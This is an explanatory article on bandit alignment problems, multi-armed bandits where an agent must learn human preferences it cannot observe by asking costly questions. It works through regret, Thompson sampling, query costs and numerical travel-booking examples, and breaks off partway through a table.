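# Bandit alignment problems: multi-armed bandits in which the reward depends on unknown human preferences

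## What a multi-armed bandit is and what it takes for granted

A bandit alignment problem is a repeated decision problem in which a machine has to learn both what its actions do and what a person wants from them. At each step the machine, called an agent, either acts or takes a penalty to ask the person a question. It never sees how well it has done. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, defined this class of problems as a small, precise model of AI alignment, the task of getting an AI system's actions to serve human interests. It extends a much older model, the multi-armed bandit.

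The name comes from the slot machine, once known as a one-armed bandit because it took its players' money. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler at a machine with several levers, or arms. Each arm pays out at random, and some pay better than others on average. The gambler doesn't know the odds and can learn them only by pulling the arms. A website operator choosing which banner ads to show to get clicks faces the same problem, as does a doctor choosing between two treatments for a series of patients.

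The agent has $N$ actions to choose from. Each action $a$ has a fixed mean reward $r_a$, which the agent does not know. At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $A_t$ and receives a reward, a random draw that does not depend on earlier draws. In the classical version, taking one action gives the agent no information about the others. The agent's history is the list of all actions and rewards so far, and a policy is a rule that turns any history into a probability for each action.

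### Regret

To score a policy, bandit theorists compare it with an agent that knew the best arm from the start. If $r^*$ is the highest mean reward, the regret over $T$ steps is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\,[\,r^* - r_{A_t}\,].$$

If two arms have mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, an agent that always pulls the first arm for 100 steps expects a total reward of 60 (own calculation). An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step expects 50, so its regret is 10. One that pulls the worse arm 30 times expects 70 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.4 = 54, so its regret is 6. Multiplying those 30 pulls by the 0.2 gap between the arms' mean rewards also gives 6. In general, regret is the sum, over all arms, of the arm's gap (how far its mean reward is below the best arm's) times the expected number of times the agent pulls it. Brunskill (2026) uses this identity to prove regret bounds in *Lecture 10*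 of Stanford's reinforcement learning course.

The total at 100 steps matters less than how it grows afterwards. The coin-tosser loses 0.1 per step for ever, so its regret is $0.1T$. Compare a policy whose regret happens to be exactly $\sqrt{T}$ (own calculation):

| Steps $T$ | Regret $0.1T$ | Average loss per step | Regret $\sqrt{T}$ | Average loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
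| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Regret is linear if it grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$, which means the average loss per step stays the same. It is sublinear if it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss shrinks towards zero. A policy with linear regret and one with sublinear regret can have lost the same amount after 100 steps, yet after a million the first can have lost a hundred times as much as the second. The course materials for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* treat sublinear regret as the sign of an efficient algorithm.

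The expectation in the formula can average only over the random draws, with the arms fixed, or it can also average over the arms that a prior makes possible. A prior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the unknown quantities before it has seen anything. Jeon and Van Roy average over both the draws and the arms, as does most of the work they build on.

Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, trace the first paper on the problem to William Thompson in 1933, who was thinking of clinical trials with two treatments. Herbert Robbins recast the problem in 1952 as one of learning, where a good policy must have low regret whatever the true means are. In 1979 John Gittins found an exact solution for the version in which the agent starts with a prior, provided that the prior treats the arms as independent and that later rewards count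 for less than earlier ones. His policy computes an index for each arm from that arm's record alone and pulls the arm with the highest index. Tze Leung Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that if a policy does well on every set of arms, its regret on a fixed set must still grow at least like the logarithm of $T$.

### Learning from counts

The arithmetic is easiest in the beta-Bernoulli bandit, where every reward is 0 or 1. Arm $a$ gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability $\phi_a$, so here $r_a = \phi_a$. The agent's belief about $\phi_a$ is a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its density at $\phi_a$ is proportional to $\phi_a^{\alpha-1}(1-\phi_a)^{\beta-1}$, and its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. When both parameters are 1, the density is flat, so beta(1,1) is the natural prior for an agent that has no idea how good an arm is.

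The posterior, the agent's belief after an observation, is again a beta distribution. To update it, the agent only needs to keep two counts per arm. A success adds 1 to the pulled arm's $\alpha$, a failure adds 1 to its $\beta$, and the other arms keep their old parameters.

Suppose an untried arm pays 1 on its first pull (own calculation). Bayes' rule multiplies the flat prior density by the probability of a success, $\phi_a$, and rescales the result to have area 1. The area under $\phi_a$ between 0 and 1 is 1/2, so the new density is $2\phi_a$, which is beta(2,1). The agent's estimate rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and its probability that the arm pays more often than not rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If the second pull fails, the belief becomes beta(2,2), with density $6\phi_a(1-\phi_a)$. The estimate drops back to 1/2, but the density is no longer flat; it is highest in the middle and falls to zero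 at both ends.

### Exploration, exploitation and four policies

An agent exploits when it pulls the arm that looks best and explores when it pulls another arm to learn more about it. If the arm that looks best really is the best, each exploratory pull earns less reward on average. But an agent that never explores may keep pulling a worse arm forever.

Russo and colleagues illustrate the choice with three arms. The agent has pulled the first two a thousand times each, with 600 successes on arm 1 and 400 on arm 2. It has pulled arm 3 only five times, with two successes. Arm 1 is almost certainly better than arm 2, but five pulls are too few to tell how arm 3 compares with either.

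A greedy agent chooses the arm with the highest estimated mean. Here that is arm 1, and since another success or failure hardly changes an estimate based on a thousand pulls, the agent will probably never return to arm 3. The risk of missing a better arm is greater early on. Russo and colleagues simulated three arms with true means of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and found that the greedy policy sometimes got stuck on an inferior one. If the worst arm succeeds on its first two pulls, its estimate rises well above the untried arms' estimate of 1/2, and further pulls lower it only to about 0.7, so the agent keeps choosing it.

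Epsilon-greedy makes the greedy choice with probability $1-\epsilon$ and otherwise picks an arm uniformly at random. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, arms 2 and 3 would each get one pull in thirty (own calculation). That guarantees exploration, but it tries arm 2 as often as arm 3, even though a thousand pulls have almost ruled out arm 2.

An upper confidence bound policy adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest total. A common bonus, also used in the Stanford materials, is $\sqrt{2\ln t / n_a}$, where $n_a$ is the number of times the agent has pulled arm $a$. After the 2,005 pulls in the example, the bonus is about 0.12 for arms 1 and 2 and about 1.74 for arm 3 (own calculation). The totals are 0.72, 0.52 and 2.14, so the agent pulls arm 3. Each pull of arm 3 shrinks its bonus, and the agent keeps pulling it as long as its total is the highest.

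Thompson sampling takes each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one. The agent draws one random value of $\phi_a$ from each arm's posterior and pulls the arm with the largest draw, so it does not have to compute that probability. For the three arms, Russo and colleagues give the resulting probabilities as about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The last figure is easy to check (own calculation). From a flat prior, two successes and three failures lead to beta(3,4), with density $60\phi_3^2(1-\phi_3)^3$. Arm 1's success probability is very close to 0.6, so arm 3 is best roughly when $\phi_3$ exceeds 0.6, and the area under the density beyond that point is 0.179. The agent therefore explores the arm that might still be best, and explores less as evidence accumulates.

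Jeon and Van Roy note that in the standard beta-Bernoulli bandit, Thompson sampling has a regret bound of order $\sqrt{NT}$. So does information-directed sampling, a policy that weighs an action's regret against the information it yields. Bubeck and Liu proved more generally that Thompson sampling's regret is at most $14\sqrt{NT}$ for any prior over rewards between 0 and 1. No policy can improve on the square root across all priors, because under some priors every policy has regret of at least $\sqrt{NT}/20$.

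Such bounds describe how losses grow, and they can be uninformative at small scale. With two arms and 100 steps, $14\sqrt{NT}$ is 198, about twice the most an agent could lose (own calculation). Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, derived a bound that is at worst $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}NT\ln N}$. The extra logarithm makes this bound grow faster with the number of arms, but it is more informative for a short run. With two arms and 100 steps it is 8.3, about half the 16.7 that choosing at random would lose on average over the flat prior. The better of two such arms has an expected mean of 2/3, while a random pick has 1/2 (own calculation).

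### Measuring what a pull teaches

That bound comes from measuring how much an agent can learn, using mutual information, which is defined in terms of entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty. If a quantity takes its possible values with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, its entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or about 0.693 nats. The mutual information between two quantities is the expected reduction in the entropy of one from observing the other, and it is the same whichever one is observed.

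For example, before the first pull of an arm with a beta(1,1) prior, success and failure are equally likely, so the outcome has an entropy of $\ln 2$. If the agent knew $\phi_a$, the outcome would still have an entropy of $-\phi_a\ln\phi_a-(1-\phi_a)\ln(1-\phi_a)$. Each term averages 1/4 over the flat prior, so the average entropy is 1/2. The mutual information between the outcome and $\phi_a$ is the difference, $\ln 2 - 1/2$, or about 0.193 nats (own calculation). Jeon and Van Roy's general formula for beta priors gives the same value.

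Later pulls of an arm give less information than earlier ones. Jeon and Van Roy show that when an agent's belief about an arm is beta$(\alpha,\beta)$, one more observation of it gives between $1/(4(\alpha+\beta))$ and $1/(2(\alpha+\beta))$ nats, though they checked the lower limit only numerically. In the example with three arms, one more pull of arm 3 gives between 0.036 and 0.071 nats and one more pull of arm 1 gives at most 0.0005, so the pull of arm 3 gives at least seventy times as much information (own calculation). The amount never reaches zero, so an agent in this model never finishes learning.

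### The reward the agent can see

All of these policies need a reward. Which count goes up by one depends on whether the arm gave a reward, and greedy and upper confidence bound policies compare average rewards. In the simplest models, such as the two-coin problem in *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani, 2025), the observation is the reward. Russo and Van Roy allow richer outcomes than a single number, but they assume that the function that turns an outcome into a reward is "fixed and known". The agent therefore always knows how good a result is, even though it may not know beforehand what result an action will produce.

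In the ordinary bandit, we assume that after every pull the agent sees a number and that this number is its reward. Bandit theorists have studied exceptions, including partial monitoring, a family of problems with limited feedback. Russo and Van Roy (2017) point out in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* that the agent in these problems may be unable to observe the reward its action generates.

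For an assistant that books trips, the assumption is false. Suppose it can try to book a dawn flight or a midday flight, and after 100 attempts at each, the airline has confirmed 95 dawn bookings and 80 midday ones. The assistant sees the confirmations, but not whether the traveller was glad to arrive early or spent the day exhausted. If it starts from a flat prior and counts each confirmation as a reward of 1, its beliefs are beta(96,6) for dawn and beta(81,21) for midday, so dawn looks clearly better.

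Suppose one traveller loves dawn flights and another dreads them. Both leave the assistant with the same history, and because a policy depends only on the history, the assistant must treat them alike. Another thousand bookings would improve its estimate of how often the airline confirms but would give it no information about which traveller it is working for. The standard policies therefore fail when the reward is unobserved. To tell the two travellers apart, the assistant has to ask, and each question takes some of the traveller's time.

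## Defining the problem: actions, observations, preferences and reward

An assistant that can ask questions must decide on each trip whether a question is worth the traveller's time. Jeon and Van Roy model this as a bandit problem in which asking a question is another action. Their definition has six components: environment actions, human queries, observations, outcome probabilities, answer probabilities, and a reward function. It builds on the hidden utility bandit, which Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* for agents that learn from several teachers.

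The older *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent with actions, observations, a history and a policy, but no reward function. The user can communicate with the agent in any way, and a solution is any policy that behaves as the user intends. This allows demonstrations, scores and comparisons, but gives no way to calculate whether another question is worth asking. Jeon and Van Roy restrict communication to a fixed list of questions and subtract a specified amount from the reward for each one asked, so every policy gets a score.

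### Environment actions and human queries

The environment actions form a finite set $\mathcal{A}_e$ with $N$ members, each of which produces an outcome in the world. The trip-booking assistant has two, booking the dawn flight and booking the midday flight. The modeller decides how finely to divide the options. With a separate action for every departure time, the assistant could discover that a traveller likes seven o'clock but not six, though it would have more to learn. The set never changes, and one booking has no effect on the next, so the model cannot represent a traveller who tires after three dawn flights in a row.

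The human queries form a second finite set, $\mathcal{A}_h$, and the modeller chooses which queries it contains. A comparison ("dawn or midday?") is easy for the traveller to answer, but a truthful answer gives only the order of the two options, which may not be enough to identify the best option. Freedman and colleagues describe a system that recommends conferences to a student. One conference has 80% applied papers and 20% theory, and another has 20% applied papers and 80% benchmarks. If a benchmark paper is worth 5 to the student, a theory paper 1 and an applied paper 8, the first conference is better, by 6.6 to 5.6. If an applied paper is worth 6 instead, the second is better, by 5.2 to 5.0 (own calculation), although the student ranks the three kinds of paper in the same order.

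The agent chooses its own question, and it can ask about an action it has never tried. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) studied a more restricted agent, which can see, for a penalty, only the reward of the action it is taking. They consider this restriction natural when the human can see something about the situation that the agent misses. But under it, the assistant would have to book a dawn flight to find out whether the traveller minds, whereas in a bandit alignment problem it can ask first.

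### Observations and their probabilities

After every action the agent receives an observation from a finite set $\mathcal{O}$. For the assistant, the possible observations include "confirmed" and "refused" after a booking, and "yes" and "no" after a question. An outcome can affect the reward only through the observation, so the modeller should give a separate observation to every result the human cares about. If delays matter to the traveller, "confirmed and on time" has to be a different observation from "confirmed but late". With more observations, the agent has more probabilities to learn.

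The unknown parameters $\phi$ determine $\rho_\phi(o \mid a)$, the probability of outcome $o$ after environment action $a$. In the example, $\phi$ consists of the airline's confirmation rates for dawn and midday. The modeller chooses a prior over these rates, which determines whether the agent can learn about one action from the results of another. Independent rates are simpler, but linking them in the prior makes sense if the same airline runs both flights.

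Jeon and Van Roy leave $\phi$ unknown because, they argue, no AI agent will ever enter the world knowing everything or nothing about it. They criticise cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier model of alignment, for assuming that the human and the robot both know the environment fully. In their own model, the human need not know $\phi$ either. For example, a traveller can say whether they like dawn flights but not how often the airline will confirm one, so the assistant can't learn everything by asking.

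The unknown parameters $\theta$ determine both the human's preferences and $\rho_\theta(o \mid a)$, the probability of answer $o$ to query $a$. The modeller has to specify how closely the answers follow the preferences. The simplest model assumes that the human always answers truthfully, and a more realistic one adds a chance of error. This assumed link lets the agent learn about the preferences by asking questions. An agent that never sees its reward can't test the assumption, because it won't notice if the flights a traveller approved of turned out badly.

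### The reward function

The reward is a function $\mathcal{R}(a, o, \theta)$ of the action $a$, the observation $o$ and the human's preferences $\theta$. The modeller specifies this function, and the agent has to learn $\theta$.

Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) explain why a modeller would not simply write down the whole reward. Writing it down is easy in chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. In more complex settings it is difficult and perhaps impossible, and an agent that optimises a wrong reward can do great harm. For example, King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turned to gold too. Van Roy remarks that the story could have ended well if the genie had been aware of its uncertainty and asked whether the king meant food too. Treating $\theta$ as unknown builds that uncertainty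 into the problem.

For the assistant, suppose $\theta$ has two possible values, one for each of the two travellers. These rewards are invented for illustration:

| | Dawn flight confirmed | Midday flight confirmed | Booking refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller who loves dawn flights | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Traveller who dreads dawn flights | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The mean reward of an action averages over its possible observations:

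$$r_a = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \rho_\phi(o \mid a)\,\mathcal{R}(a, o, \theta) \quad \text{for } a \in \mathcal{A}_e.$$

If the airline confirms 95% of dawn bookings and 80% of midday bookings, a dawn booking has a mean reward of 0.95 for the first traveller and 0 for the second. A midday booking has a mean reward of 0.4 for both (own calculation). For an assistant that considers the two travellers equally likely, the expected reward is 0.475 for dawn and 0.4 for midday. Without asking, it would book dawn, which is the worst choice for the second traveller.

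### One step of the problem

At step $t$ the events happen in this order:

1. The agent starts with its history $H_t = (A_0, O_1, A_1, O_2, \ldots, A_{t-1}, O_t)$, which holds observations where the history in an ordinary bandit holds rewards.
2. The agent draws its action $A_t$, an environment action or a query, with the probabilities that its policy gives.
3. The environment returns an outcome with the probabilities $\rho_\phi$, or the human returns an answer with the probabilities $\rho_\theta$. Either way, this is the observation $O_{t+1}$.
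4. The agent earns the reward $R_{t+1} = \mathcal{R}(A_t, O_{t+1}, \theta)$ but doesn't see it.
5. The agent adds $A_t$ and $O_{t+1}$ to its history.

When the agent asks a question, it can work out how much reward it loses by asking, provided that amount doesn't depend on $\theta$. After a confirmed dawn booking, it can't tell whether its reward was 1 or 0.

### The objective and the regret

The agent's goal is to maximise its long-run average expected reward,

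$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\,[R_{t+1}].$$

The limit inferior is needed because a running average may not converge. If a policy's average keeps oscillating between 0.3 and 0.5, the policy scores 0.3.

To compare policies over $T$ steps, Jeon and Van Roy use regret, as in an ordinary bandit:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\,[\,r^* - R_{t+1}\,], \qquad r^* = \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,\mathcal{R}(A_t, O_{t+1}, \theta) \mid \theta, \phi, A_t = a\,].$$

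The paper writes the benchmark with "arg max", which would give the best action instead of its reward, and conditions on $\theta$ alone, although its later definition of the best action conditions on both $\theta$ and $\phi$. Omitting $\phi$ can set the benchmark too low. If a traveller is equally happy with either flight and both confirmation rates have a flat prior, an adviser who knew only $\theta$ would expect 1/2 from each flight, so the benchmark would be 1/2. But the better of the two flights has an expected rate of 2/3, so an agent that found it would have negative regret from then on (own calculation).

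An agent whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ also achieves the highest long-run average reward. Regret is still useful as a second measure because any finite total penalty for asking questions vanishes from the long-run average. Suppose each question reduces the reward by 1, and one assistant asks 5 questions while another asks 5,000, after which both always book the best flight. Not counting missed bookings, the questions lower the average reward over a million steps by 0.000005 and 0.005 respectively (own calculation). Both reductions approach zero as the number of steps grows, so the two assistants have the same long-run average, but their regrets remain at least 4,995 apart.

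Freedman and colleagues consider this kind of regret insufficient for the hidden utility bandit because it ignores the value and cost of questions. The benchmark assumes $\phi$ and $\theta$ are known from the start, so it needs no questions, and even the best agent has some regret against it. They would rather compare an agent with the best policy available to an agent that starts with the same uncertainty and has to ask its own questions. That comparison is fairer, but the policy is usually intractable to compute, so they test their algorithm in experiments over a finite run instead. The full-knowledge benchmark is enough to distinguish linear from sublinear regret, and Jeon and Van Roy use it for that purpose.

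### How it differs from a classic bandit

| | Classic bandit | Bandit alignment problem |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | The mean reward of each arm | The outcome probabilities ($\phi$) and the human's preferences ($\theta$) |
| What the agent sees after an action | Its reward | An outcome or an answer, never its reward |
| What pulling an arm teaches | How well the arm pays | How likely each outcome is, but not what it is worth to the human |
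| Can an action that is never best be worth taking? | No, if the arms are independent | Yes, a human query can |
| What exploration costs | The gap between the arm's mean reward and the best one | The same gap for an environment action; the best mean reward plus the price for a query |

In a classic bandit, the agent only needs to estimate each arm's mean reward, not understand why it is high or low. In a bandit alignment problem, the mean reward depends on two unknowns, which are how likely each arm is to produce each outcome and how much the human values those outcomes. An agent that knows exactly how often an airline confirms each request may still book dawn flights for a traveller who hates them. It may also know the traveller's preferences but keep requesting a flight that the airline rarely confirms.

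The assistant learns about $\phi$ only from confirmations and about $\theta$ only from answers. In the problem that Krueger and colleagues study, exploring an arm is useful only if the agent pays to see the result, because it otherwise learns nothing about the arm. In a bandit alignment problem, the agent learns about outcomes whenever it acts, which can make a question unnecessary. For example, if the airline confirmed only 30% of dawn bookings, midday would be better even for the traveller who loves dawn (0.4 against 0.3), so the assistant would have no reason to ask (own calculation).

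It also affects when to ask. Krueger and colleagues argue that, with a known number of steps, their agent should make all its queries at the start, because a step without a query leaves it with the same information and less time to use it. This reasoning doesn't apply here, because the assistant can learn from steps in which it doesn't ask. An assistant that at first believes the airline refuses most dawn bookings may reasonably not ask about them, but asking may become worthwhile after it sees several confirmed.

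With the rewards that Jeon and Van Roy assign, a query is never the best action, because it loses reward and the environment actions never do. In a classic bandit with independent arms, an agent that was certain an arm was not the best would have no reason to pull it, because the pull would give information only about that arm. Here the agent does have a reason to query, because queries are its only source of information about $\theta$. Krueger and colleagues similarly point out that giving up some reward to observe the reward is always worse than not observing it, but an agent that never observes it learns nothing.

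Exploration also loses more reward than in a classic bandit, where two arms that are hard to tell apart have nearly the same mean reward, so confusing them loses little. Suppose two arms each give a reward of 1 about half the time and 0 otherwise, and their means differ by 0.1. Telling them apart takes roughly 200 pulls of each, which brings the standard error of the difference down to 0.05, half the gap. Only the pulls of the worse arm lose reward, 20 in total. Now suppose the gap comes from the human's preferences and shows up only as a difference of 0.1 in how often the human answers "yes" to two questions. The agent needs 400 questions, and if each one reduces its reward by 1, it loses at least 400. With a gap of 0.01, it needs a hundred times as many observations, so it loses 200 through pulls or at least 40,000 through questions (own calculation), because the loss per pull shrinks with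 the gap while the loss per question stays the same.

### What a question should cost

The definition does not require a query to have a negative reward, but Jeon and Van Roy recommend one because questions have real costs. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a clinical trial, where measuring how well a treatment worked requires expensive medical tests. They also point out that keeping a person on call to answer immediately is costly.

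The modeller has to choose the penalty for a query, $c$, relative to the rewards for acting. A query earns $-c$ and also uses up the step, so it adds $r^* + c$ to the regret. In an ordinary bandit, regret stays the same if 10 is added to every arm's reward. Adding 10 to every environment reward here would preserve the differences between flights, but each query would add 10 more to the regret. It is therefore sensible to assign zero reward to a step in which the human gets nothing done.

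If asking a question deducts nothing from the reward, the model of Krueger and colleagues becomes an ordinary bandit, because the agent can see the reward of every action it takes. In a bandit alignment problem, the agent either asks or acts at each step, so a question uses up a step even when nothing is deducted. In Freedman and colleagues' conference recommender, for example, the only loss from asking a professor is that the student gets no recommendation that day. Rewarding a question as highly as the best action would defeat the purpose of the model, because the assistant could ask questions forever with no regret and never book a flight.

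If the price is too high, the agent should never ask. Suppose the assistant already knows the confirmation rates, considers the two travellers equally likely, and can find out which one it has with a single truthful answer (own calculation):

- If it never asks, it always books dawn. It loses nothing with one traveller and 0.4 per trip with the other, so its expected regret is 0.2 per trip, or 20 over 100 steps.
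- If it asks at the first step, it gives up a booking worth 0.675 on average, pays the price $c$, and makes no mistakes afterwards. Its regret is $0.675 + c$.

If asking subtracts 1 from the reward, it reduces the regret from 20 to 1.675. Over these 100 steps, asking is worthwhile only if it subtracts less than about 19.3. Above that, the best policy is to book dawn flights every time, even though the person may dread them. Over 1,000 steps, the threshold is about 199.3.

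The limit keeps rising with the number of steps, so under the long-run average, a question that resolves the uncertainty is worth any finite loss of reward. Freedman and colleagues instead discount later rewards. If each step counts for 99% of the one before, the weights add up to 100 and the limit is again 19.3. The long-run average suits an assistant that will work for the same person indefinitely. If its work may end at any time, discounting is more suitable.

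### The practice behind the definition

Jeon and Van Roy had in mind post-training, the stage in which developers adapt a language model to what its users want before releasing it. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train the model on examples written by people. They then use comparisons between answers to fit a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. Finally, they train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

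Jeon and Van Roy see this as "explore then exploit". Developers gather information without weighing its cost, then use it after release without exploring further. Over a long enough deployment, the model is almost sure to encounter cases the feedback didn't cover. Developers can repeat the cycle, but Jeon and Van Roy consider that highly suboptimal too. They blame a framing of alignment that doesn't count costs and rewards over a long horizon. If questions have a cost and good outcomes earn a reward, an agent that maximises reward has its own reason to ask only while the answers are worth the cost.

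Freedman and colleagues agree with the description. They write that researchers had already proposed collecting feedback in rounds, but most deployed systems still relied on data collected beforehand. They cite surveys from 2023 and 2024, so this may no longer be true of the newest systems.

Van Roy has since worked on the problem with language models, as a co-author of a Google DeepMind paper. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of collecting feedback for a model with nine billion parameters. The offline method collects every comparison using answers from the starting model, then trains once. The periodic method retrains after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons and uses the improved model to write the next answers. The online method updates both the reward model and the language model after each batch. A further version also estimates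 how uncertain the reward model is, and collects feedback on the pair of answers for which the reward model's predictions vary most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this version performed as well as the offline method did with 200,000.

A larger model trained on real human feedback made the choices instead of people, so the size of the gain with human raters is still unknown. Asghari and colleagues also counted comparisons but deducted no reward for them, and they measured how often the trained model's answers beat the starting model's, not the reward lost while learning. Their result supports the complaint that collecting all the feedback in advance wastes much of it, but it doesn't test the choice between asking for feedback and acting, which is what a bandit alignment problem adds.

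## A worked instance with numbers

To compare policies, Jeon and Van Roy needed a specific case. Jeon and Van Roy call theirs the beta-Bernoulli bandit alignment problem, after the classic bandit in which an agent learns by counting successes and failures. It works as follows:

- There are $N$ environment actions, or arms. Arm $a$ produces outcome 1 with probability $\phi_a$ and outcome 0 otherwise.
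- Each arm has one query. The human answers "yes" with probability $\theta_a$ and "no" otherwise.
- All $2N$ probabilities have independent flat priors, beta(1,1).
- A query earns −1 whatever the answer. An arm earns $\theta_a$ if its outcome is 1 and $1-\theta_a$ if its outcome is 0.

The number $\theta_a$ therefore determines both how often the human says "yes" and how much the outcome is worth. If $\theta_a = 0.8$, the reward is 0.8 when the outcome occurs and 0.2 when it doesn't. If $\theta_a = 0.5$, the human is indifferent and the reward is always 0.5.

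Averaging over the two outcomes gives the arm's mean reward:

$$r_a = \phi_a\theta_a + (1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(2\phi_a-1)(2\theta_a-1).$$

Both forms multiply out to $1-\phi_a-\theta_a+2\phi_a\theta_a$ (own calculation). In the second form, the first bracket is positive if the outcome is more likely than not, and the second is positive if the human wants it more than not. An arm's mean reward is above 1/2 when the two brackets have the same sign, that is, when a wanted outcome is likely or an unwanted one is unlikely. If either $\phi_a$ or $\theta_a$ is 1/2, the mean reward is 1/2 whatever the other is.

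In one of their proofs, Jeon and Van Roy replace the reward with one that depends on two coin tosses. One coin lands heads with probability $\phi_a$, the other with probability $\theta_a$, and the arm earns 1 if they match. This leaves the mean reward unchanged. The best arm, which they describe as the one whose outcomes and preferences are most "aligned", need not be one where the two probabilities are equal. With $\phi_a = \theta_a = 0.6$ the mean reward is 0.52, while $\phi_a = 1$ and $\theta_a = 0.6$ give 0.6 (own calculation).

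Good arms are rarer here than in the classic bandit, where one arm in ten has a mean reward above 0.9. A mean reward that high requires $\phi_a$ and $\theta_a$ to be both above 0.9 or both below 0.1, and some arms that meet this condition still fall short. About one arm in 93 has a mean reward above 0.9 (own calculation).

### Three arms

Suppose the travel assistant can book three flights. Flight 1 usually comes with a hot meal, which the traveller would mostly rather skip. Flight 2 lands early slightly more often than not, and the traveller likes that. Flight 3 is occasionally stuck overnight, which the traveller hates. The numbers are invented (own calculation):

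| Arm | $\phi_a$ | $\theta_a$ | $\phi_a\theta_a$ | $(1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a)$ | Mean reward $r_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hot meal) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 2 (early landing) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| 3 (night at the airport) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Flight 3 is the best choice because its outcome rarely occurs and the traveller doesn't want it. An agent that took the outcome as its reward would see averages of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 and settle on flight 1, the worst of the three, losing 0.48 per step compared with flight 3. An agent that only asked about the traveller's preferences, and then booked the flight whose outcome the traveller most wants, would choose flight 2 and lose 0.26 per step.

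Even a nearly correct reward can lead to the worst choice. Van Roy gives an example with three states, in which the agent passes through a stepping stone with a reward of −1 to reach a goal with a large reward, then spends a long time in a neutral state before it can try again. If the designer mistakenly gives the stepping stone a twentieth of the goal's reward, the agent stays there forever and its true reward is −1 at every step, the lowest average possible.

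### What the agent can estimate

The agent doesn't know these probabilities, but its beliefs about $\phi_a$ and $\theta_a$ remain independent, so it can put its posterior means $\hat\phi_a$ and $\hat\theta_a$ into the formula for $r_a$ to get its expected reward. After $k$ ones in $n$ observations, it estimates a probability as $(k+1)/(n+2)$, the same rule Russo and colleagues use for the classic bandit.

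Suppose the assistant books each flight 100 times and asks about each ten times, and the counts match the true probabilities exactly (own calculation):

| Arm | Ones in 100 outcomes | $\hat\phi_a$ | "Yes" in 10 answers | $\hat\theta_a$ | Expected reward before asking | Expected reward after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.892 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.369 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.598 | 8 | 0.750 | 0.5 | 0.549 |
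| 3 | 10 | 0.108 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.5 | 0.761 |

After 300 bookings and no questions, the assistant has good estimates of all three outcome probabilities but still expects 0.5 from every flight, because without answers $\hat\theta_a$ stays at 1/2 and the second bracket is zero. If it had instead asked thirty questions and booked nothing, $\hat\phi_a$ would be 1/2 and it would again expect 0.5 from every flight. With both bookings and answers, it ranks the flights correctly.

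### What one question is worth

Thirty questions cost 30 in fees alone, so the assistant needs to know how much each one adds. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) defines the value of information as the improvement over the best expected value available without measuring. The definition is easiest to apply when only one quantity is unknown.

Suppose an agent has two arms and knows that $\phi_1 = 1$ and $\phi_2 = 0.5$. Arm 1's outcome always occurs, so $r_1 = \theta_1$. Arm 2's mean reward is 0.5 whatever the human wants. The prior for $\theta_1$ is flat, so without asking, the agent expects 0.5 per step from either arm.

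If it asks once about arm 1, it gets a "yes" or a "no" with equal probability (own calculation):

- After a "yes", its belief about $\theta_1$ is beta(2,1), with mean 2/3. It takes arm 1 and expects 2/3 per step.
- After a "no", its belief is beta(1,2), with mean 1/3. It takes arm 2 and expects 1/2 per step.

The average of 2/3 and 1/2 is 7/12, so asking raises the expected reward by 1/12 per step. To ask, the agent gives up 1.5, which is the fee of 1 plus the 0.5 it would have earned by acting. Since 18 × 1/12 = 1.5, asking is worthwhile if more than 18 steps remain afterwards.

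### How many questions to ask

Now suppose the agent decides in advance how many questions to ask about arm 1. With a flat prior, every possible number of "yes" answers is equally likely. For each one, the agent takes arm 1 if its posterior mean is above 1/2 and arm 2 otherwise (own calculation):

| Questions | Possible posterior means of $\theta_1$ | Reward the agent then expects per step | Average | Gain per step |
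|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2, 2/3 | 0.583 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 3/4 | 0.583 | 1/12 |
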